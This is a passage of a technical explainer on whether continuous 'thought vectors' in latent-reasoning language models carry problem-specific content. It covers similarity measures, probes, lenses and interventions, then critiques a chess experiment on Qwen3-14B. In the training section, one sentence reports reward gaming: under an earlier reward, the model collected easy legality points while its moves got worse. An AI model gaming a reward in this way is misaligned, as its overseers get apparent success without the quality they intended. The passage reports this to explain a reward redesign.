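But those 84 layers are only useful if the thought vectors depend on the question. Suppose $z_k(x) = m_k$ for every $x$. Then the vector fed back after the first 12 layers is the same for a question about John's lawn as for one about a train ticket, so it contains nothing the model worked out about the lawn. The later positions have to start again from the question, and the longest chain that depends on the input is back to 12 layers. We could store the six averages $m_1, \dots, m_6$, insert them all at once and get exactly the same answers in a single pass. A Coconut model with a pure fixed scaffold is therefore equivalent to a pause-token model, except that it uses seven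 passes instead of one.

A small deviation $d_k(x)$ could in principle carry the result of one pass into the next, but counting layers can't show whether it does.

### Soft prompts, sinks and registers

Fixed vectors can also help by steering the model's output, without giving it anywhere to compute. A soft prompt is a short series of learned vectors placed before every input, and *Thinking Without Words* (2026) describes soft-prompt methods as optimising continuous prompt embeddings to steer what a model generates. Later positions attend to these vectors and pick up their values, which changes how the model processes later text. For example, a learned vector can make a model answer more briefly without containing any facts about the question. A fixed thought vector might steer the model in the same way. When LatentChem's thought vectors are removed, the model switches to numbered steps,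 which looks more like the loss of a formatting instruction than the loss of a calculation.

An attention sink is a token that absorbs attention that isn't needed elsewhere. A head's attention weights must add up to one, so even a head that finds no useful token must put its weight somewhere. A sink takes the excess and contributes very little. Removing it shifts that weight to other tokens, which may disturb the output even though the sink held no information. Brauer and colleagues argue that their dots are not sinks, because swapping the states at the dots moved the model towards one specific answer.

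Register tokens come from image models, where developers append a few learned vectors to the image patches. Like pause tokens, they have a fixed input, but their internal states can vary with the image. Gist tokens take this variation further, because training makes the model summarise a long text in the internal states at a few of them. The model can then store those states and reuse them in place of the text.

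### From a benefit back to the thought vectors

If a model does better with latent positions than without them, the positions could be working like the dots in DeepSeek V3, like a soft prompt or like a sink. A constant vector is enough for all three, so the improvement is not evidence that the thought vectors contain anything about the problem. If the chess model played worse without its latent positions, that would not settle the question either, because Ledger and Metronome both fail without theirs.

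A more informative comparison keeps the positions but makes their input vectors constant. Compared in this way with pause tokens trained on the same curriculum, Coconut scored ten points higher on GSM8k and tied on ProsQA. Even the GSM8k lead might not come from problem-specific content. Pause tokens all share one learned embedding, while a scaffold can have a different vector at every position, and that variety might help even if none of the vectors depend on the problem. Ruling this out would require a control with a separate learned vector for each of the six positions.

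## How can one tell which of the two a latent token is?

Researchers can check whether thought vectors depend on the input by comparing them across many inputs. To find out whether the model uses that dependence, they have to change the vectors and see what happens to the answer.

### Cross-input similarity

The quickest check is to run the model on many inputs and compare the thought vectors at the same latent position. The cosine similarity of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. Cross-input similarity is the average of this number over all pairs of inputs $x_1, \dots, x_N$:

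$$S_k = \frac{2}{N(N-1)} \sum_{a<b} \frac{z_k(x_a) \cdot z_k(x_b)}{\lVert z_k(x_a) \rVert \, \lVert z_k(x_b) \rVert}$$

Kshirsagar's figure of 0.99 is a measurement of this kind. In the larger of his two runs, he used 100 boards, which make 4,950 pairs, and averaged the results over the four latent positions.

A latent token can carry input-specific content even when its cosine similarity across inputs is this close to 1, so the value doesn't prove that the token is a fixed scaffold. Suppose one input produces the vector (10, 1, 0) and another produces (10, 0, 1). Their dot product is 100 and each has length $\sqrt{101}$, so their cosine similarity is 100/101, or 0.990. Yet we can identify the input from the second number alone. The next layer can distinguish the two inputs just as easily. With the weights (0, 1, −1), it computes 1 for the first input and −1 for the second, and the shared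 10 drops out.

We can work out how much room a given similarity leaves. Suppose all $N$ vectors have the same length $r$. The squared length of their average $m_k$ is the average of all $N^2$ dot products between them. $N$ of these pair a vector with itself and equal $r^2$, and the rest average $S_k r^2$. The deviations $d_k$ account for whatever is left of $r^2$:

$$\lVert m_k \rVert^2 = r^2\left(\frac{1}{N} + \frac{N-1}{N} S_k\right), \qquad \overline{\lVert d_k \rVert^2} = r^2 - \lVert m_k \rVert^2 = r^2\,\frac{N-1}{N}\,(1 - S_k)$$

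With many inputs, the typical deviation is therefore $\sqrt{1 - S_k}$ times the length of the vector. At a similarity of 0.99 that is $\sqrt{0.01}$, or 10%. (For the two vectors above it is 7%, because the average of only two vectors lies halfway between them.)

A variation of 10% is more than enough to carry input-specific content. The chess model's vectors have 5,120 entries, in a 16-bit format that can distinguish numbers less than 1% apart. The spread in LatentChem is only 2.3%, which corresponds to a similarity of roughly 0.9995, and a probe could still partly recover ring counts from those vectors.

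### Hidden states are similar to begin with

Unrelated hidden states in a transformer often point in nearly the same direction. If they pointed in all directions equally, the hidden states of two random words would have an average cosine similarity of 0. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) found an average of about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 of GPT-2 and almost 1 in the last layer. Coconut takes its thought vectors from the last layer, so in a GPT-2 model, thought vectors from different inputs may have a similarity near 1 and be no more alike than the hidden states of two random words.

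This crowding into a narrow cone is called anisotropy. Sometimes a few coordinates with very large values, like the 10 in the example, produce most of it. In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) list several causes suspected in earlier work, including the training objective, the effect of rare words on the gradients, and self-attention. They also found that the directions in which hidden states already vary most receive an unusually large share of the gradient, so ordinary training may keep strengthening them. They don't see anisotropy as simply a defect, because concentrating on a few directions may help a model generalise.

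So a similarity figure needs a baseline from the same model and layer. For their image models, Li and colleagues used ordinary text and image tokens, which varied far more between inputs than the latent tokens did. Kshirsagar ran the feedback loop on the base model before any chess training and got a similarity of 0.87. That corresponds to deviations of about 35% of the vector's length, compared with 10% for a similarity of 0.99. He warns that the base model had never taken its own hidden states as input, so the baseline may partly reflect unfamiliar input.

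The other remedy is to subtract the mean. In the example, the mean is (10, 0.5, 0.5), and subtracting it leaves (0, 0.5, −0.5) and (0, −0.5, 0.5). Only the difference between the original vectors remains, so the cosine similarity, which barely reflected that difference before, is now −1.

But averaging the similarities again after subtracting the mean is useless, because the deviations add up to zero by construction. If they have equal lengths, their average similarity is exactly $-1/(N-1)$ whatever they contain, which is about −0.01 for 100 boards. A better test is whether the deviations form meaningful groups. If they carry information about the board, they might be more similar between positions with the same side to move than between positions with different sides to move. Two phrasings of the problem about John's lawn should have deviations closer to each other than to that of the problem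 about train tickets. Kshirsagar reports only raw similarities, so his 0.99 doesn't show whether the remaining 10% is grouped in this way.

A lot of variation between inputs isn't conclusive either. In Aswal and colleagues' pause-token model, differences between logic puzzles accounted for 98.7% of the variance in the final-layer states at the latent positions, yet deleting the pause tokens didn't change accuracy on the same task.

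### Probes and their controls

A probe tests whether researchers can recover a particular fact from the thought vectors, not only whether the vectors differ. They collect vectors for inputs where they know the fact, such as how many times a year John's lawn needs cutting, train the probe on these, and then test it on new inputs. Testing on new inputs is essential because each vector has 5,120 numbers, so a linear probe can usually fit even random labels for 100 inputs perfectly.

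Even if the probe recovers the 3 cuts per year from new problems, the vector might not contain the 3. It might contain only the 4 inches, the 2 inches and the half inch a month, copied from the question, in which case the probe has done the arithmetic. Control tasks help to estimate how much the probe contributes. Researchers might assign an arbitrary colour to each possible number of cuts and train the same kind of probe to predict the colour. If it does nearly as well on this task, it is flexible enough to learn almost anything from the vectors, and its success on the real task is weak evidence of how the model organises the information. Simple linear probes are less prone to this problem, but they miss facts that the model encodes in a more complicated way.

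The probe may also be detecting something that only correlates with the fact. For example, problems with more steps tend to be longer, so a vector that encodes only length would help predict the number of steps. A fair test compares the probe's accuracy with that of a prediction from length alone.

Li and colleagues used the model itself as a probe. They collected the latent tokens that an image model produced for a picture, then gave the model those tokens without the picture and asked it 30 new multiple-choice questions about the same objects. For comparison, they had models guess from the question text alone. This design avoids training a separate probe, but the model had learned to answer with the picture present, so it might fail without the picture even if the latent tokens contained useful information.

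A failed probe shows only that this kind of probe couldn't learn this fact from this many examples. The failure is stronger evidence that the fact is absent if the same probe succeeds elsewhere in the same model, for instance at the last word of the question. Even then, the vector could hold a fact nobody thought to look for. A failed probe therefore doesn't show that the mutual information $I(X; Z_k)$ is zero, although a successful one gives a lower bound on it.

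### Lenses

A lens translates hidden states into words and needs no labels. The logit lens computes $\mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell))$, where $h_\ell$ is the state at layer $\ell$ and $W_U$ is the matrix that turns final-layer states into word scores. It works badly in earlier layers, which may encode the same concept along different directions than the final layer does.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens to correct for that. It first translates the state into the final layer's coordinates with a matrix $J_\ell$:

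$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\mathrm{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad \mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

The derivative describes how a small change to the state at position $t$ in layer $\ell$ affects the final-layer state at the same or a later position $t'$. The lens uses the average of this derivative over positions and over 1,000 prompts resembling pretraining text, which picks out words that a state makes the model more likely to produce in general rather than in one particular context. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked to count to five and introspect, the lens showed "halfway" and "done" in the middle layers, though neither word was in the prompt or the output.

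In roughly the first third of the model, the lens's output is mostly noise. The lens also covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, which is a serious restriction for chess. Kshirsagar could read off kings, queens, knights, bishops and pawns, but not rooks, squares or whole moves, because the model splits these into several tokens.

Before using the lens at the latent positions, he tested it on written chess reasoning from the same model. At layer 28 of 40, it identified the piece the model was about to name roughly 94% of the time, while the logit lens almost never did. He argues that the incoherent output at the latent positions is therefore evidence about the thoughts, not the lens. The test makes that output better evidence than it would be from an untested lens, but there are reasons to doubt that the 94% accuracy carries over to the latent positions.

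At a written position, the model starts from a word's embedding and produces another word. At a latent position, it starts from one of its own final-layer states and is never trained to produce a word. If it stores facts about the board there, they need not be encoded as words like "knight". The matrix $J_\ell$ is also an average over ordinary text, and the path from layer 28 to the output may differ at latent positions. Even if the lens works well on text, it might therefore detect only, say, 10% of the pieces stored at latent positions.

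Calibrating the lens properly would require latent positions with known content. One could block the answer's access to the board and train a model to name a piece, so that the information has to pass through the latent positions. If the lens found the piece in that model, failing to find it in the ordinary model would be much stronger evidence that the latent positions there don't contain it.

Aswal and colleagues found that the logit lens recovered intermediate results more often from their pause-token model than from CODI, so finding such results in a latent token doesn't show that they came from feeding vectors back.

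### What each intervention changes

Replacing only the thought vector still lets the latent positions attend to the question, so the model may have needed the internal states at those positions even if the answer doesn't change.

| Intervention | Destroys | Leaves intact |
|---|---|---|
| Mean substitution | Differences between inputs | The shared pattern, the latent positions, attention to the prompt |
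| Cross-input swap | The match between vector and input | All the usual features of a thought vector, attention to the prompt |
| Noise of matched length | The vector's direction, including the shared pattern | Its length, the latent positions, attention to the prompt |
| Removal | The vectors, the internal states there, the sequence length | The prompt and the answer's direct access to it |
| Length-matched padding | The vectors | The sequence length and places to compute |
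| Zeroing | The vector's direction and length | The latent positions and access to the prompt |
| Causal tracing | The original question, which another question replaces | Internal states copied from the original run |

If each position gets its own average $m_k$, **mean substitution** is the most direct test of whether $d_k(x)$ matters. Kshirsagar instead averaged thought vectors from 30 other boards and put the same vector in all four positions, which erased the differences between steps as well as those between boards. Aswal and colleagues separated these two kinds of difference by removing or keeping the average for each step, the average for each problem and the remainder in turn. They took the overall and step averages from the training set, so these averages contained no information about the test problems.

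Averaging also shortens vectors. The average of many vectors with cross-input similarity $S$ has about $\sqrt{S}$ times their length, which is 99.5% at a similarity of 0.99 and 55% at 0.3. The substitute therefore has almost normal length in a model with a near-fixed scaffold but is unusually short in a model whose vectors vary a lot. Rescaling it to the usual length avoids this.

**A cross-input swap** avoids this problem because the model itself produced every replacement vector. It can also give a more specific result. If the model gives the answer to the problem the vectors came from (the donor), as Ledger did, the vectors carried information about that problem and the model used it. The two problems need different answers, and researchers should check how often the donor's answer appears without a swap. They should also replace the vectors at every latent position, because if they replace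 only the first, the model can look at the question again and produce correct vectors for the rest. Kshirsagar's discussion mentions swapping in another board's thoughts as though he had tried it, but none of his six conditions does so.

**Noise** means something different in each of these experiments. Kshirsagar replaced each thought vector with a random one of the same length as his average vector. In 5,120 dimensions, two random directions are almost perpendicular (their cosine similarity is typically about 0.014), so almost none of the original direction remained. Li and colleagues matched their noise to the mean and standard deviation of the real latent tokens. If they did this separately for each coordinate, the noise preserved the shared part $m_k$, and the test was closer to mean substitution. Aswal and colleagues added a small amount of noise to the original vector rather than replacing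 it.

**Removal** deletes the latent positions. It is the only one of these tests that leaves the model fewer positions to compute in, but it also shifts all later tokens and can change the format of the answer, as it did in LatentChem.

**Length-matched padding** is meant to correct for the shift. Kshirsagar filled the four positions with the embedding of the padding token, which models normally ignore, and let the model attend to it. This lowered the rate of legal moves more than removal did, so the padding wasn't neutral. Unlike removal, padding also let the model compute at these positions, so the test is closer to replacing the tokens with an unfamiliar constant vector than to removing them.

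**Causal tracing** is the method by which Aswal and colleagues copied internal states from one problem's run into another's. They measured how far the second run's word probabilities were from those of the first, both with the copied states ("patched") and without them ("corrupted"), using the Kullback-Leibler divergence (0 means identical). The effect of copying the states at site $s$, a layer and position, is

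$$\mathrm{IE}(s) = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{patched}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

If the second problem moves the output a distance of 4 and the copied states reduce that distance to 1, the effect is 0.75. A negative value means copying increased the distance.

### Why zeros are different from noise

Zeros and random noise contain equally little information about the board, but only zeros made the chess model collapse. The likely reason is how transformers handle a vector's length. Before each attention step, models like this one rescale the state by its typical entry size:

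$$\mathrm{norm}(z) = \frac{z}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{D}\sum_i z_i^2 + \varepsilon}}$$

Here $D$ is the number of entries, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Each entry is then multiplied by a learned factor. Rescaling brings noise to a normal size, so the position's queries, keys and values are also normal in size. A zero vector stays zero, so its query is also zero in a model without bias terms. Every earlier position then gets the same score, and attention spreads evenly over the whole prompt. The resulting state is an average of the prompt, which the next rescaling enlarges to normal size.

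The model never encountered zeros in place of its thoughts during training, so the collapse may have nothing to do with losing their content. Kshirsagar included the zero condition to test how well the model tolerates unfamiliar input. Similarly, Li and colleagues found that filling the latent tokens with near-zero values made one image model repeat itself, although replacing them with noise made little difference.

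Any large enough change can cause this kind of damage. Aswal and colleagues amplified parts of the thought vectors by a factor of up to 100. On logic puzzles, the answers of their Llama pause-token model barely changed until the strongest setting, where they suddenly started to flip. They suspect that the states had left the range the model could handle. As a control, they amplified random directions by the same factor. On arithmetic, this flipped answers about as often as amplifying the directions they had selected as important, so the flips there don't show that those directions were special.

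### Backup circuits

Intervening on a latent token can also leave the answer unchanged even though the model normally uses that token. Suppose a variant of Ledger takes the number of cuts, 3, from its thought vectors and multiplies it by 100 dollars, but works out the number from the question if the vectors are missing. Deleting the vectors leaves the answer at 300, as it does in Ornament, whose vectors do nothing.

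A swap can expose the difference. The variant of Ledger receives a plausible 5 in place of the 3, so nothing triggers its fallback to the question, and it answers 500. Another option is to disable the backup by blocking the answer's attention to the question, but this unusual condition can itself cause damage.

Aswal and colleagues point out that a model may have several circuits for the same behaviour, so it could use its latent thoughts when they are present and still stay accurate when they are deleted. They therefore don't treat their deletion results as proof that the model bypasses its thoughts. But the possibility of a backup circuit isn't evidence that the model uses them either. On logic puzzles, copying states from the latent positions also failed to restore the original answer, which makes a hidden role for the thoughts less likely.

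### Controls and sample size

Matched controls are meant to separate the effects of feeding vectors back from the effects of the accompanying training, which interventions on a single model can't do. Aswal and colleagues' pause-token model has Coconut's curriculum without its feedback loop. Another control keeps the loop but disturbs the curriculum by drawing examples from other stages 30% of the time. Aswal and colleagues also inserted latent positions into ordinary GPT-2 models that had never learned to use them, to see which patterns the measuring method produces by itself.

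Kshirsagar mainly compares the same model before and after reinforcement learning, which isolates what reinforcement learning changed. He didn't train a pause-token version, so his experiments can't show whether feeding its vectors back gave the chess model any benefit that fixed tokens wouldn't have.

Small samples make null results look stronger than they are. On 100 boards, removing the thoughts after reinforcement learning reduced the chess model's legal moves by one, with a p-value of 1.00. On 1,000 boards, it reduced the legal-move rate by 2 percentage points, as 44 boards went from legal to illegal and 24 went the other way. With $b$ losses and $c$ gains among $n$ boards, the standard error of the change is about $\sqrt{b+c}/n$, or 0.8 points here. At the same rates, 100 boards would give a standard error of 2.6 points and a margin of about 5 points either way, so a 2-point loss would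 be indistinguishable from no change.

Kshirsagar treats the larger sample's p-value of 0.021 as significant, but it is above the stricter threshold of 0.01 that he used elsewhere to account for testing five conditions. Noise had no significant effect on 1,000 boards, but a loss of up to about 2.6 points is still within the margin of error.

The measured effect of noise also depends on which inputs are tested. Noise turned 33 legal moves into illegal ones and 21 illegal moves into legal ones, a net loss of 1.2 points. If Kshirsagar had tested only the 567 boards where the undisturbed model played a legal move, he would have counted the 33 losses and none of the gains, for an apparent loss of 5.8 points. According to Kshirsagar, Switch, a latent-reasoning model for maths, was tested on problems selected in this way. Matched noise reportedly lowered its score by 9.5 points on problems it had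 already solved using its latent path. Some of that loss could come from answers flipping at random.

Finally, researchers need to run the unchanged model more than once. Two runs of the same chess model gave 61 and 58 legal moves out of 100 because of small numerical differences in the computation. That gap is larger than the effect of removing the model's thoughts.

### An order for the tests

It makes sense to start with cheap measurements and move on to interventions that disturb the model more:

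1. Collect thought vectors from many inputs, including more than one type of task. Compute the cross-input similarity, convert it to a deviation size, and compare it with ordinary positions in the same layer.
2. Subtract the average for each position. Probe the deviations for facts that should matter, with new inputs, control tasks and simple predictors such as length.
3. Replace each thought vector with the average for its position, then with the vector from an input that has a different answer. Record how often the donor's answer appears as well as how often the model is wrong.
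4. Remove the latent positions. If performance drops, compare this with constant vectors of normal length in the same positions.
5. Trace the internal states at the latent positions, whatever the thought vectors turned out to contain.
6. Repeat the tests on a matched control, with enough inputs to detect the smallest effect that would matter.

The main patterns have these readings:

| Facts readable in the deviations? | After a swap | After removal | Most likely reading |
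|---|---|---|---|
| No | No change | No change | Fixed scaffold that the model doesn't need (Ornament) |
| No | No change | Worse | Fixed scaffold that the model needs (Metronome) |
| Yes | No change | No change | Readable information that the model doesn't use (Echo) |
| Yes | No change | Worse | The model needs the positions or the shared pattern, but not the readable information |
| Yes | Donor's answer | Worse | Working scratchpad (Ledger) |
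| Yes | Donor's answer | No change | Scratchpad with a backup |
| No | Donor's answer | Either | Scratchpad whose content the probe missed |

If a swap produces wrong answers that aren't the donor's, the vectors may carry only part of the information required for the answer, or the mismatch between the question and the latent tokens may disrupt the model's computation. Swapping between two problems that differ in a single number helps to separate these cases. A model that uses the donor's number should give the donor's answer, while disruption could lead to any wrong answer.

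In the rows where the swap changes nothing, tracing can still show whether the model uses the internal states at the latent positions to compute something about the question.

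## What did the chess experiment find?

Kshirsagar trained a language model to choose chess moves, with four thought vectors in place of part of its written reasoning. The vectors were nearly identical for every board, and the model played about as many legal moves when he replaced them with random ones. So the model doesn't seem to use the vectors as a scratchpad or to need their fixed pattern. It still wrote out most of its reasoning in words, and none of his interventions changed that written reasoning.

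The study is a preprint by one independent researcher, Kshirsagar, who trained each model only once. The first version, posted on 23 July 2026, used 100 test boards. A later version added a test on 1,000 boards.

### How he trained the model

He started from Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, and trained it to imitate 12,002 worked examples. Each example contains the position in one line of text, the best move according to the chess engine Stockfish, and an explanation in five sections: king safety, checks, captures and trades, threats, and improvement. The trained model always answered in the right format but played a legal move on only 38 of the 100 test boards.

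He then trained this model further in two separate ways. In one branch, it kept writing out all five sections and he applied reinforcement learning. The model generated four answers for each board, and training made the higher-scoring ones more likely. An illegal move, an unreadable answer or a false announcement of checkmate scored −1. A legal move scored

$$R = e^{-c/120}$$

where $c$ is how much worse the move was than Stockfish's choice, in hundredths of a pawn. The best move scored 1, and a move that threw away half a pawn scored 0.66. An earlier version of the reward added up separate points for legality and quality, and the model collected the easy legality points while its moves got worse.

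In the other branch, he followed Coconut's curriculum, with two latent positions for each section. Legality was 46% after he replaced the section on king safety and 48% after he also replaced the one on checks. It fell to 19% when he replaced captures and trades too. He had decided in advance to stop if it fell below 20%, so he didn't try the last two stages. He went back to the model with four thought vectors and trained it for 150 steps of reinforcement learning with the same reward.

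This latent model reads the board, passes through its four latent positions, writes three sections of explanation and then gives its move. These are the results on the 100 test boards:

| Model | Legal moves | Stockfish's top move | False checkmate claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning, imitation only | 38 | 9 | 28 |
| Written reasoning, after reinforcement learning | 52 | 10 | 0 |
| Latent model, before reinforcement learning | 48 | 10 | 19 |
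| Latent model, after reinforcement learning | 61 | 9 | 0 |

### More legal moves, but not better ones

The latent model ended up nine legal moves ahead of the model that wrote everything out. It was already ahead before reinforcement learning, which added 14 legal moves with written reasoning and 13 with thought vectors. The early lead might have come from the thought vectors or from the latent model's two extra rounds of imitation training. Separating the two explanations would have required a model with the same extra training but with the first two sections deleted and nothing in their place.

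Kshirsagar doesn't report a significance test for the rise from 48 to 61, but his other figures are enough to calculate one. On 42 boards, the latent model played a legal move both before and after reinforcement learning, so it lost 6 of its original 48 legal moves and gained 19. If reinforcement learning made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 1.5% of the time. When run again, however, the same trained model played only 58 legal moves, which changes the split to 6 and 16 and the probability to about 5%. The gain is probably real, but a single training run and 100 boards don't establish it firmly.

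The quality of the moves didn't improve. All four models found Stockfish's top move on 9 or 10 boards. On the 42 boards where both versions of the latent model played legally, the median difference in quality was zero, and the average slightly favoured the version before reinforcement learning. Kshirsagar says that random legal moves would match Stockfish almost 10% of the time, because a typical position has about ten legal moves. A normal middlegame position has closer to thirty, so this baseline looks too high unless his dataset contains many positions with few options.

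He compares the flat accuracy with an earlier result in chess. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on chess puzzles, with rewards from a chess network that solves 95% of such puzzles. The models levelled off at 25 to 30% of puzzles solved. Six untrained versions all scored 0.0% when asked to write down the board after one to five given moves. Hwang and colleagues concluded that these models know too little chess for reinforcement learning to build on.

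Something similar may be limiting the latent model, but I wouldn't call it the same ceiling, as Kshirsagar does.

Their models improved before levelling off, while his model's accuracy never rose. Their prompts also listed the legal moves, so they hardly tested legality, whereas his model has to determine which moves are legal.

### Checkmates that weren't there

Before reinforcement learning, the latent model falsely claimed checkmate on 19 of the 100 boards. On one of them, it wrote that the rook on e7 "delivers a perpetual check, trapping the Black King with no escape". The check comes from a bishop on e6, and Black can block it by moving a knight to f7. On an unrelated board, the model wrote the same sentence about a rook on h7, although Black isn't in check.

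Kshirsagar calls this templated confabulation. He collected 96 false announcements and measured the similarity between texts from different boards, on a scale where 1 means identical. The average was 0.68, compared with 0.27 for explanations of ordinary moves. Part of that gap is expected, because a model has little to write about trades or threats once it has announced that the game is over. Explanations of real checkmates would be a fairer comparison. The 96 texts also come from repeated runs on the same 100 boards, so they represent far fewer than 96 separate mistakes.

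The thought vectors don't seem to trigger the template. The model made 20 false announcements with the vectors replaced by an average, 17 with them replaced by noise, and 22 with them removed.

After reinforcement learning, the false checkmate announcements disappeared on the 100 boards, and only 5 remained on 1,000 boards. The reward gives false checkmates −1, the lowest possible score, so training penalised them directly, although he describes their decline as a side effect because the reward has no separate term for them. None of the 100 boards was a real checkmate, so the model may have learned either to recognise checkmate better or not to announce it.

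The end of the false announcements may also explain the entire gain in legal moves. An answer that announces checkmate doesn't give a legal move, and an audit confirmed that the latent model's 48 legal moves were genuine ones. Leaving out the boards with false announcements gives:

| Model | Legal share before reinforcement learning | Legal share after |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 38 of 72 (53%) | 52 of 100 (52%) |
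| Latent model | 48 of 81 (59%) | 61 of 100 (61%) |

When either model tried to move, it was about as likely to play a legal move before reinforcement learning as after. This comparison could hide some improvement, because the boards that led to false announcements that the game was over may be harder than average. Still, the simplest explanation for the gain is that the model stopped declaring the game over and attempted moves instead, with about the same success rate as before.

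### How similar the thought vectors were

These are the average cosine similarities between thought vectors for different boards, over all 100 boards:

| Model | First vector | Second | Third | Fourth | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, no chess training | 0.922 | 0.933 | 0.953 | 0.689 | 0.874 |
| Imitation only | 0.919 | 0.855 | 0.868 | 0.608 | 0.812 |
| Latent model, before reinforcement learning | 0.989 | 0.991 | 0.993 | 0.996 | 0.992 |
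| Latent model, after reinforcement learning | 0.989 | 0.991 | 0.993 | 0.996 | 0.992 |

The curriculum produced the near-constant vectors, and reinforcement learning did not change them. The four vectors for a single board still differed from step to step, with similarities of 0.31 to 0.64.

Unfamiliar input may have distorted the first two rows, but not the first vector, which the model computes from ordinary text before anything is fed back. For that vector, the typical deviation from the average was 28% of the vector's length in the original Qwen model and 10% in the latent model. For the fourth vector, it was 56% in the original and 6% in the latent model. Training therefore removed most of the variation between boards, and what remained in the trained model shrank slightly at each step.

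On written reasoning, the Jacobian lens was most useful in layers 26 to 29, and by layers 34 to 38 the ordinary logit lens was almost always right too. At the latent positions, the Jacobian lens's output in layers 26 to 29 was mostly incoherent and looked very similar across boards.

Kshirsagar gives no success rate for the latent positions to compare with the 94% on written text, so it isn't clear how complete the failure was. The experiment also lacks a calibration on latent tokens whose content is known. *qwen3-8b-parallel-cot*, a model built for this kind of test, could provide one. Each of its latent tokens holds the entire state of a small grid of cells, and its answer depends on those tokens. A trained readout decodes the cells, but the lens could still miss them if the model doesn't encode them as words.

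### Six conditions

Kshirsagar ran the latent model unchanged and with five interventions on its thought vectors:

| What stands at the latent positions | Legal before RL, 100 boards | Legal after RL, 100 boards | Legal after RL, 1,000 boards | Readable answers, 1,000 boards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own vectors | 48% | 58% | 56.7% | 100% |
| One average vector, four times | 48% | 58% | 56.5% | 100% |
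| Random vectors of the same length | 48% | 60% | 55.5% | 100% |
| Nothing (positions removed) | 44% | 57% | 54.7% | 100% |
| Padding tokens | 39% | 53% | 46.1% | 83.3% |
| Zeros | 1% | 9% | 11.3% | 19.0% |

(RL stands for reinforcement learning.)

Replacing the thought vectors with random ones, which contain nothing about the board, did not measurably reduce the model's legal moves before or after reinforcement learning. The trained model also played 60 legal moves with random vectors, compared with 48 for the earlier model with its own vectors. The improvement from reinforcement learning therefore doesn't depend on what the thought vectors contain. This is the best evidence for the paper's main claim, that the gain is in the weights and not in the scratchpad.

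The trained model usually chose the same move, too. It repeated its normal choice on 92 of 100 boards with the average vector, 91 with random vectors and 82 with the positions removed. Before reinforcement learning, it repeated its choice on 82 boards with random vectors. Two unchanged runs can also differ, as the scores of 61 and 58 show, and he doesn't report how often they choose the same move. So 92% agreement could be as high as the setup allows.

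The larger test of 1,000 boards appears to include 900 that were set aside for training. The original 100 boards came from a shuffled pool of 4,500, and the rest of the pool was used for reinforcement learning. The 1,000 boards come from the same shuffled order. This overlap doesn't seem to have inflated the results, because the unchanged model did no better on the larger set.

Removing the latent positions cost 2 percentage points on 1,000 boards, a small loss that doesn't pass a correction for testing five conditions.

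### Zeros break the answer, not the chess

Padding and zeros did far more damage, but mostly to the format of the answer. With zeros, only 190 of 1,000 answers were readable, but 113 of those (59%) contained a legal move, slightly more than the unchanged model's 56.7%. With padding, 833 answers were readable, and 461 of those (55%) contained a legal move.

These percentages could be too high, because the model may have produced readable answers mainly on easier boards. A figure that Kshirsagar discarded helps to check this. He first calculated that the model's moves with zeros matched its normal moves 87.5% of the time, then found that he had left out the unreadable answers. Counting those as disagreements gave 14 matches on 100 boards. The two figures are consistent if 16 answers were readable and 14 of those matched the normal move.

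When the model answered with zeros in place of its thought vectors, it nearly always chose the same move it would have chosen with them intact. It must have got that move from somewhere other than the thought vectors. Legality fell to 9% or 11% mainly because the model failed to finish its answers.

### Did reinforcement learning make the model more robust?

Kshirsagar argues that reinforcement learning made the model more robust to disruption of its thoughts. When zeros replaced its thoughts, the model played 1 legal move before reinforcement learning (2% of its normal score of 48) and 9 after (16% of its normal score of 58). The gap of 13 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 23 and remains statistically significant after correction for five tests.

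The gain disappears in raw counts. With zeros, the model lost 47 legal boards before reinforcement learning and 49 after. He reports both calculations and prefers the shares, because the later model had more legal boards to lose. That preference is reasonable, but a result that depends on the choice of measure is weak support for a central claim.

The paper also reports a p-value below 0.001 for the change from 1 board to 9, but that value comes from comparing each version of the model with its own normal run. Comparing the two versions directly gives a p-value between 0.008 and 0.02, depending on whether the 9 boards include the original one.

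Reinforcement learning probably did change something, but the change may have had little to do with thoughts. Zeros mainly stop the model from finishing its answer, and the reward penalised unreadable answers, so the model may just have become better at producing a readable answer from abnormal input. He doesn't report how many answers were readable with zeros before reinforcement learning, which would show whether this explanation is right.

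For the other four interventions, the gaps grow in the order he predicted, from 0 for the average vector to 10 points for padding, but every confidence interval includes zero. He ran the 1,000-board test only on the later model, so the test can't show whether robustness increased.

### Giving the thoughts a training signal

According to Kshirsagar, the training signal during reinforcement learning reached only the words the model wrote, not the thought vectors. Perhaps the vectors stayed the same because nothing pushed them to change. He tested this with another 150-step run from the same latent model.

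At each latent position in this run, the model:

1. scores its whole vocabulary and keeps the 20 most likely tokens
2. divides their scores by 4, which makes the lower-ranked ones more competitive
3. adds random noise (of a type called Gumbel noise) and picks the token with the highest total
4. feeds that token's embedding into the next position.

Picking a single token would normally block the training signal, so the backward pass computes gradients as if the model had used a weighted mixture of all 20. This lets reinforcement learning adjust which tokens the model picks as its thoughts.

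The new mechanism immediately lowered the share of legal moves from 48% to 44%. Training then raised it to 50%, well below the main run's 61%. False checkmate announcements fell from 26 to 15 and stayed there. Excluding the boards with these announcements, the model played legally 59% of the time at both the start and the end, much like the latent model in the main run. The variant did worse than the main run mainly because it kept falsely announcing checkmate.

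This is weak evidence that thought content can't help. The training signal is an approximation, and Kshirsagar acknowledges that the method may simply be harder to train. The run also replaced continuous thoughts with four ordinary tokens, so it tested something closer to a short hidden text. He doesn't report how similar the thoughts were across boards after this training, so we can't tell whether the extra signal made them depend on the board.

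### Where the weights changed

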